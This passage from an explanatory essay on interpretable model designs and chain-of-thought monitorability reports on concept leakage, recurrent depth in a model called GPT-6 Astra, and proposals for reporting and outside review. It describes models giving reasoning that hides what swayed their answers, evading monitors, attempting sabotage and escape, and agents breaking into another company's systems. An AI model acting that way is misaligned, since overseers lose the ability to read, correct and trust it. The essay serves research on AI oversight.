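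| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest activation in the top row is nearly nine times the largest in the bottom row. Normalisation reduces this ratio to less than two and restores the spread-out pattern exactly. The evaluators looked at activations before normalisation, where this pattern is easy to miss, but the next layer receives the restored pattern.

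The trained models appeared to use this loophole. For one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", a researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found many more unrelated texts among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but performance returned when the model could again use spread-out features, which suggests that the model had relied on them. Anthropic later added a warning that a neuron with a clear theme at its strongest activations may have several meanings at weaker ones.

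A constraint can make the part people inspect look simpler while the rest of the model carries the same information in another form. To check for this, researchers have to examine everything the next layer receives.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applied a stricter rule to a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active for a token. All the others were zero, which left no small activations to restore. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

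The drawback was that the sparsely activated model's MLP layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's. According to the fitted formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without losing performance requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide. This adds far less overhead than weight sparsity, but the experiment used only very small models and very simple text.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

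The constraints so far leave people to work out what each neuron means. A concept bottleneck model starts with the meanings. It computes

$$c = \phi(x), \qquad y = \psi(c),$$

where $x$ is the input, $c$ is a list of scores for concepts that people have named, and $y$ is the prediction. The first function, $\phi$, can be a deep network. The second is usually a weighted sum. A model that identifies birds might first score "yellow beak" and "webbed feet", then use only those scores to choose a species. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the species, and it minimises

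$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi(x), c\big),$$

where $y$ and $c$ are now the correct labels and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. A user who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and get a new prediction.

#### Leakage

The scores are normally numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose two species of gull both have yellow beaks. The network could give one a score of 0.8 and the other 0.9. A person would read both as "yes", but the second function can tell the species apart by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Researchers call this leakage, and it hides information in the size of a number, much as the onion code does.

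*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage. A network scored handwritten digits on two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit both answers are "no", so the concepts shouldn't help decide whether it is odd or even. A classifier given only the two scores still did clearly better than guessing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) found that image models often scored a concept without relying on the relevant part of the picture.

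Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of the capacity for leakage, since $k$ concepts can then carry at most $k$ bits. But the model loses accuracy if the list omits something the prediction depends on. A score could also encode something other than its named concept in rare cases where a wrong score adds little to the training loss.

Another response is to give the model a separate channel $u$ for everything the concepts leave out:

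$$x \rightarrow (c, u) \rightarrow y.$$

This reduces the need for leakage. Researchers can also measure how much of a prediction goes through $u$, although the information that goes through it is not tied to named concepts.

#### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Early versions for text mostly handled classification. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several from 2024 and 2025, including some in which a language model proposes the concepts. Its own method instead learns concept dimensions at several layers of a transformer, so it needs no fixed list of concepts, but someone still has to work out what each dimension means.

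The most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a tool that labelled more than a trillion tokens with them. They placed the bottleneck between the last layer and the output. In simplified form, it writes the model's final vector $h$ as a sum, which also splits the logit $\ell_y$ of each token $y$:

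$$h = \sum_i c_i v_i + u, \qquad \ell_y = \sum_i c_i\,(v_i \cdot W_y) + u \cdot W_y.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for the token, and $u$ is everything outside the named concepts. If a concept has a score of 0.5 and $v_i \cdot W_y$ is 2, the concept adds 1 to the token's logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7.

The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. An auditor can see that a concept raised a word's probability and can turn the concept down, but the layers that produced the score of 0.5 are still an ordinary transformer. The exact sum also doesn't rule out leakage, because the scores are continuous numbers.

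Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate how the concepts affect performance. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concepts caused a small loss in efficiency that did not grow with scale, and the share of the prediction that went through them increased. Guide Labs chose the interpretability measures itself, and none of them tests whether people can follow the computation below the bottleneck.

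### Restricting numbers to a few values

Some researchers would also limit which values a parameter can take. A weight of −1, 0 or 1 means "count against", "ignore" or "count in favour", whereas a weight of 0.3172 has no obvious meaning. A related proposal restricts a unit's weights to non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Training would push the weights towards extremes such as (0, 1, 0), where the unit selects one input.

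Language models can work with very coarse weights. Microsoft's BitNet models, which were designed for efficiency rather than interpretability, use only −1, 0 and 1 in most of their layers. But coarse weights alone don't make a large network readable. The XOR network's weights and biases are all small whole numbers, and a billion such numbers would be as hard to follow as a billion decimals. Any gain in readability comes mainly from the zeros, which remove connections.

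Gao and colleagues tested a version of this idea on activations by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. The circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy. Some nodes needed more values, such as one with separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Models with more non-zero weights were generally easier to restrict to two values, even though their circuits were larger. Making circuits smaller can therefore conflict with limiting the values their nodes take.

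### Does a readable model have to be a worse one?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable designs in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin argued that an explanation added after training can't be completely faithful, since it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use for this purpose. When many different models fit the data about equally well, Rudin expects at least one of them to be simple.

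The usual reply is that hard tasks need complicated models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already taken this view and proposed a compromise:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Each $h_i(x)$ is the strength of an understandable concept, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight. A deep network sets the weights separately for every input, but training penalises weights that change quickly between similar inputs. The resulting model behaves like a linear model near each input and like a deep network overall. The model performed as well as ordinary networks on digits and small tabular datasets, but its explanations are only local, and the network that sets the weights is still opaque.

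Rudin's argument is strongest for data like that in the COMPAS example, where a few columns already have clear meanings. A language model's input has no such columns, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can write Python code. But the measurements don't support a general rule that readable models must be much worse. The penalty depends on how much of the computation the designers try to make readable. Sparse attention and Guide Labs' bottleneck have small penalties, but each leaves most of the network unchanged. Weight sparsity applies to nearly every step and requires at least a hundred times as much compute.

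That cost reflects current training methods and chips, so it could fall a long way, but it could still be too high for a developer whose competitors don't pay it. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. If so, no constraint would make those models readable without losing the ability. They more modestly suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, so that the expensive design would cover only the behaviour that auditors most need to understand.

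## Whether developers should avoid opaque architectures

Weight sparsity requires developers to rebuild nearly every step of a model. A much milder constraint is to keep the ordinary transformer and avoid adding loops or feedback that let the model do long reasoning outside the text. Researchers at the leading AI companies recommended a similar constraint in 2025. A year later, one of those companies reportedly used a looped design in its flagship model.

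### Advice from 2025

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues made the case for avoiding opaque architectures, in the position paper that explains why a transformer must write out long calculations. Its 41 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They gave two reasons why a model might write its reasoning down. The task may take more steps than the model's layers can perform, or the model may tend to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't need to. Loops and feedback weaken the first reason, and training pressure, such as a penalty for long reasoning, can weaken the second.

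Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (safety documents released with new models) and use them in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that has no monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if it deployed the model. These recommendations are much weaker than a ban, and the researchers even warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out better safety methods.

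The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers more directly in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It said they should prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need written reasoning for serial work, until interpretability methods provide similar insight. But developers usually try a new design because they expect a better or cheaper model, so all else is rarely equal. The Forum gave the example that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. This example does not settle what a developer should do when the gain in capability is large.

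### The GPT-6 Astra case

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that had improved OpenAI's next model but would make less of its reasoning visible. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, applied to part of the model. Recurrent depth is attractive because a model that runs 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

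Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the position paper, replied within hours. He called the reporting confused but, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* pointed out, didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that collects much of the public exchange, quotes the main technical claim that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

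Doubling a model's depth is a small change compared with the thousandfold increase that latent reasoning could bring. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but saw a serious risk that developers would gradually move to many more loops.

Outsiders couldn't check Pachocki's figure, though, and its meaning depends on how OpenAI counts. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that a limit on loops per token would offer little reassurance if Astra used the variant of recurrent depth in which opaque paths grow with the length of the text. The details of Astra's architecture aren't public, so it is unclear whether it does.

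#### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The company compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the tests by Guan and colleagues that Google DeepMind also ran on DiffusionGemma.

| What the monitor can read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
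| --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the top row came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the opinion. Some of the improvement in the middle row came from quirks of the tests.

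Astra was also much better at controlling its own chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models benchmark questions with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing it all in lowercase. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A high score is bad for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also shape it for other reasons.

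The third change was in what Astra could do without written reasoning. A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they would take a person. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought had grown about tenfold. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the result. In another independent test, cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

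OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway, because it was more likely than Sol to follow safety and security restrictions. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Tomek Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI by then, added that the monitors the company uses in practice still worked reliably. Those monitors read both reasoning and actions.

OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not define the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that it evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. Without a stated limit, outsiders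 cannot judge whether this further decline was acceptable under OpenAI's own policy.

### Was the architecture to blame?

Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or to training that directly rewarded certain kinds of reasoning text. Pachocki gave a similar explanation but listed three causes. Models now work in complicated settings where their reasoning mixes with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

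The denial in the system card is narrower than Korbak's. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in *controllability*. But recurrent depth should most directly affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which the statement doesn't cover. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rose together, and a model that depends less on its reasoning text presumably has more freedom over what to put in it.

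*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't fully explain Astra's time horizon without written reasoning. The author expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability, but the estimate was 30. Something else would have to account for the remaining factor of about 3 to 6, such as recurrent depth, a change in training, or training data that describes how companies monitor chains of thought. But the expected range is only one commentator's extrapolation, and the 30-minute estimate may be too high.

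The evidence on controllability points more towards training. OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning made earlier models less able to control their reasoning text, but in Astra this ability grew during reinforcement learning. Before Astra, Anthropic's Claude models also scored much higher on controllability than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic had accidentally trained on their chains of thought. Whatever the cause in Astra, models can score highly without loops.

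Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reacted to the first news report by writing that it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt's main concern was that once a company has a working looped design, it can add loops until nearly all of the reasoning happens in activations. Someone can share this concern and still accept that recurrent depth did little harm in Astra. Korbak, who didn't blame the architecture, also wanted companies to commit never to train a fully recurrent frontier model.

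OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by training two versions of a model, one with loops and one without, until they predict text equally well, and then comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

### OpenAI's November study

In November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026). Pachocki and Korbak were among the authors, although Korbak had left the company by then. The researchers studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect a model's ability without a chain of thought and its control over its chain of thought, which they used as stand-ins for monitorability.

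Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $t$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raising that probability to 1/3 lowers the perplexity to 3.

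Better prediction plausibly reduces the need for written reasoning, because much human text gives results without the working. To predict the end of "23 × 17 = 391", a model has to do the multiplication inside its layers, since the text leaves no room for intermediate steps. Training that improves such predictions therefore also teaches the model to reason without writing out the steps.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data, by contrast, could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but take them together as evidence that models will become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

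The study supports Korbak's point that monitorability can fall without any change in architecture, and also the critics' point that architecture can matter. It doesn't establish how much of the drop in Astra's monitorability, if any, was caused by recurrent depth.

OpenAI's pretraining history fits the first explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the company's published figures as showing little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Astra, which is much better at working without text, arrived during that improvement.

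*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without a chain of thought, and adds that architectural changes can increase this ability further. Models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too, including size and number of layers, so the correlation alone can't show how much of this ability comes from better prediction.

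If better pretraining makes models harder to monitor, keeping the ordinary transformer would only slow the loss of monitorability. Developers can't avoid lower perplexity without giving up a main source of progress. They still have good reason to limit loops, which are easier to avoid and have no natural stopping point.

### Reporting instead of a ban

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's system card, Redwood Research asked companies to do three things. The paper did not attribute the drop to Astra's architecture or propose a maximum depth.

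Under the proposal, companies would first report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, preferably as opaque serial depth. To protect trade secrets, a company could express its models' depth as a multiple of a named open-weight model's depth. An outside evaluator would verify the report, possibly without seeing the architecture. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator could be enough.

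The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. If they covered only released models, they would arrive after a company had built a product around a design, when abandoning it costs more than at the prototype stage.

Companies would also share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check the unredacted results and run their own tests. One proposed measure would compare capability gains with and without a written chain of thought. Suppose that for every 10 points models gained overall on a capability index, they have historically gained 8 without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raised the overall score by 10 points and the score without a chain of thought by 15, the 7 points above the expected 8 would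 suggest that the architecture disproportionately helps hidden reasoning.

Outside review has some precedent. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood assessed OpenAI's evidence about a training error and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. But reviewers' access can be limited. During AISI's evaluation of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

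Finally, Redwood Research wants each company to publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture hasn't reduced monitorability, and how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly how much they invest in risky architectures.

Some of this reporting may already have a legal counterpart. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice turns the kind of report that the 2025 position paper requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A filing could inform a regulator without exposing a design to competitors, but researchers elsewhere would learn little unless someone published the results. The Stack also cites the EU AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems. Logging alone wouldn't solve the problem,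 because a company could keep complete records of a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

### What restraint would cost

It is hard to tell how much performance developers would lose by avoiding loops and feedback. In the small models described earlier, adding feedback raised benchmark scores by only about 2 to 3 points. If the gains are similar at larger sizes, developers would sacrifice far less by avoiding feedback than by adopting weight sparsity. Feedback could help much more on tasks with many dependent steps, as in the shuffling experiment, and developers of AI agents care about such tasks.

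Competition makes it difficult for a company to give up a useful technique, even when the loss is modest, because it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. The Astra reports could have made this worse by convincing rivals that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning, and Pachocki said the reply was meant to prevent a race to abandon it. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argued that everyone would benefit from shared limits, since nobody wants highly capable models that can cause severe harm without being detected.

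Developers also have a selfish reason to keep reasoning readable, because they use it to find faults in their own models. The investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, relied heavily on chains of thought. Greenblatt, who led Redwood's part of the investigation, said latent reasoning would have greatly undermined the work. This benefit may keep companies from adopting fully unreadable models, but each small step toward them can still look worthwhile on its own.

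In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a summary of the essay, reports that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that Pachocki thinks it can't solve the problem alone. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. To delay a model over monitorability in the same way, OpenAI would need a monitorability standard that a model could fail.

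Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting depth than they first appear. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that publishing frontier training methods helps other developers catch up, so disclosure should require an extraordinary public benefit. But a depth figure reveals much less than a training method. OpenAI has also published its perplexity measurements. Pachocki, quoted by Mowshowitz, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

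Enforcing any limit on depth is more difficult, because it requires agreed rules about which states count as readable, and the two existing methods already classify mixtures of tokens differently. Companies could also keep each model within the limit while letting several models exchange vectors. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report depth and describe how their agents communicate.

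Verification through interviews also depends on employees' willingness to speak to outsiders. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak. Two of them said the company had cited their communication with outside organisations as the reason. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. As Understanding AI notes, the remaining employees can't easily tell which account is right, and some may soon have to decide whether to raise concerns themselves. A reporting scheme would need to clearly protect what employees may tell an evaluator.

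In an open letter, the three researchers argued that companies should not adopt changes that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. This standard is stricter than a limit on depth because it would also apply to training methods. Taken literally, it might even apply to better pretraining.

### Other ways to keep models open to inspection

Developers might be able to restore some monitorability through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. For a given question, with reasoning $C$ and output $Y$, mutual information is

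$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If a yes-or-no answer is equally likely to go either way before someone reads the reasoning, and 90% predictable afterwards, the reasoning supplies about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

The method doesn't need labels or a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing what caused it. In the health test, Astra's seemingly independent justification could have predicted its answer very well while leaving out the influence of the patient's opinion.

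Developers could also monitor activations instead of relying on text. Achiam considers chains of thought too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year monitors based on mechanistic interpretability would be at least as good as those that read chains of thought. Greenblatt doubted that strong, working tools would exist by then, and noted that activation monitors could also outperform chain-of-thought monitors if chains of thought became useless. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if a useful method will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early, without a replacement.

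For now, the research on latent reasoning supports the doubters, since its best results come from small models and problems with known intermediate values. The Frontier Model Forum's condition for dropping its preference is that interpretability should provide similar insight, and it hasn't yet done so.

Some designs that look opaque may turn out to be readable, as DiffusionGemma's vectors mostly did. A ban on all hidden feedback would have excluded that model. Under the kind of policy Redwood proposes, a developer could name the tests in advance and use such a design only if it passed them.
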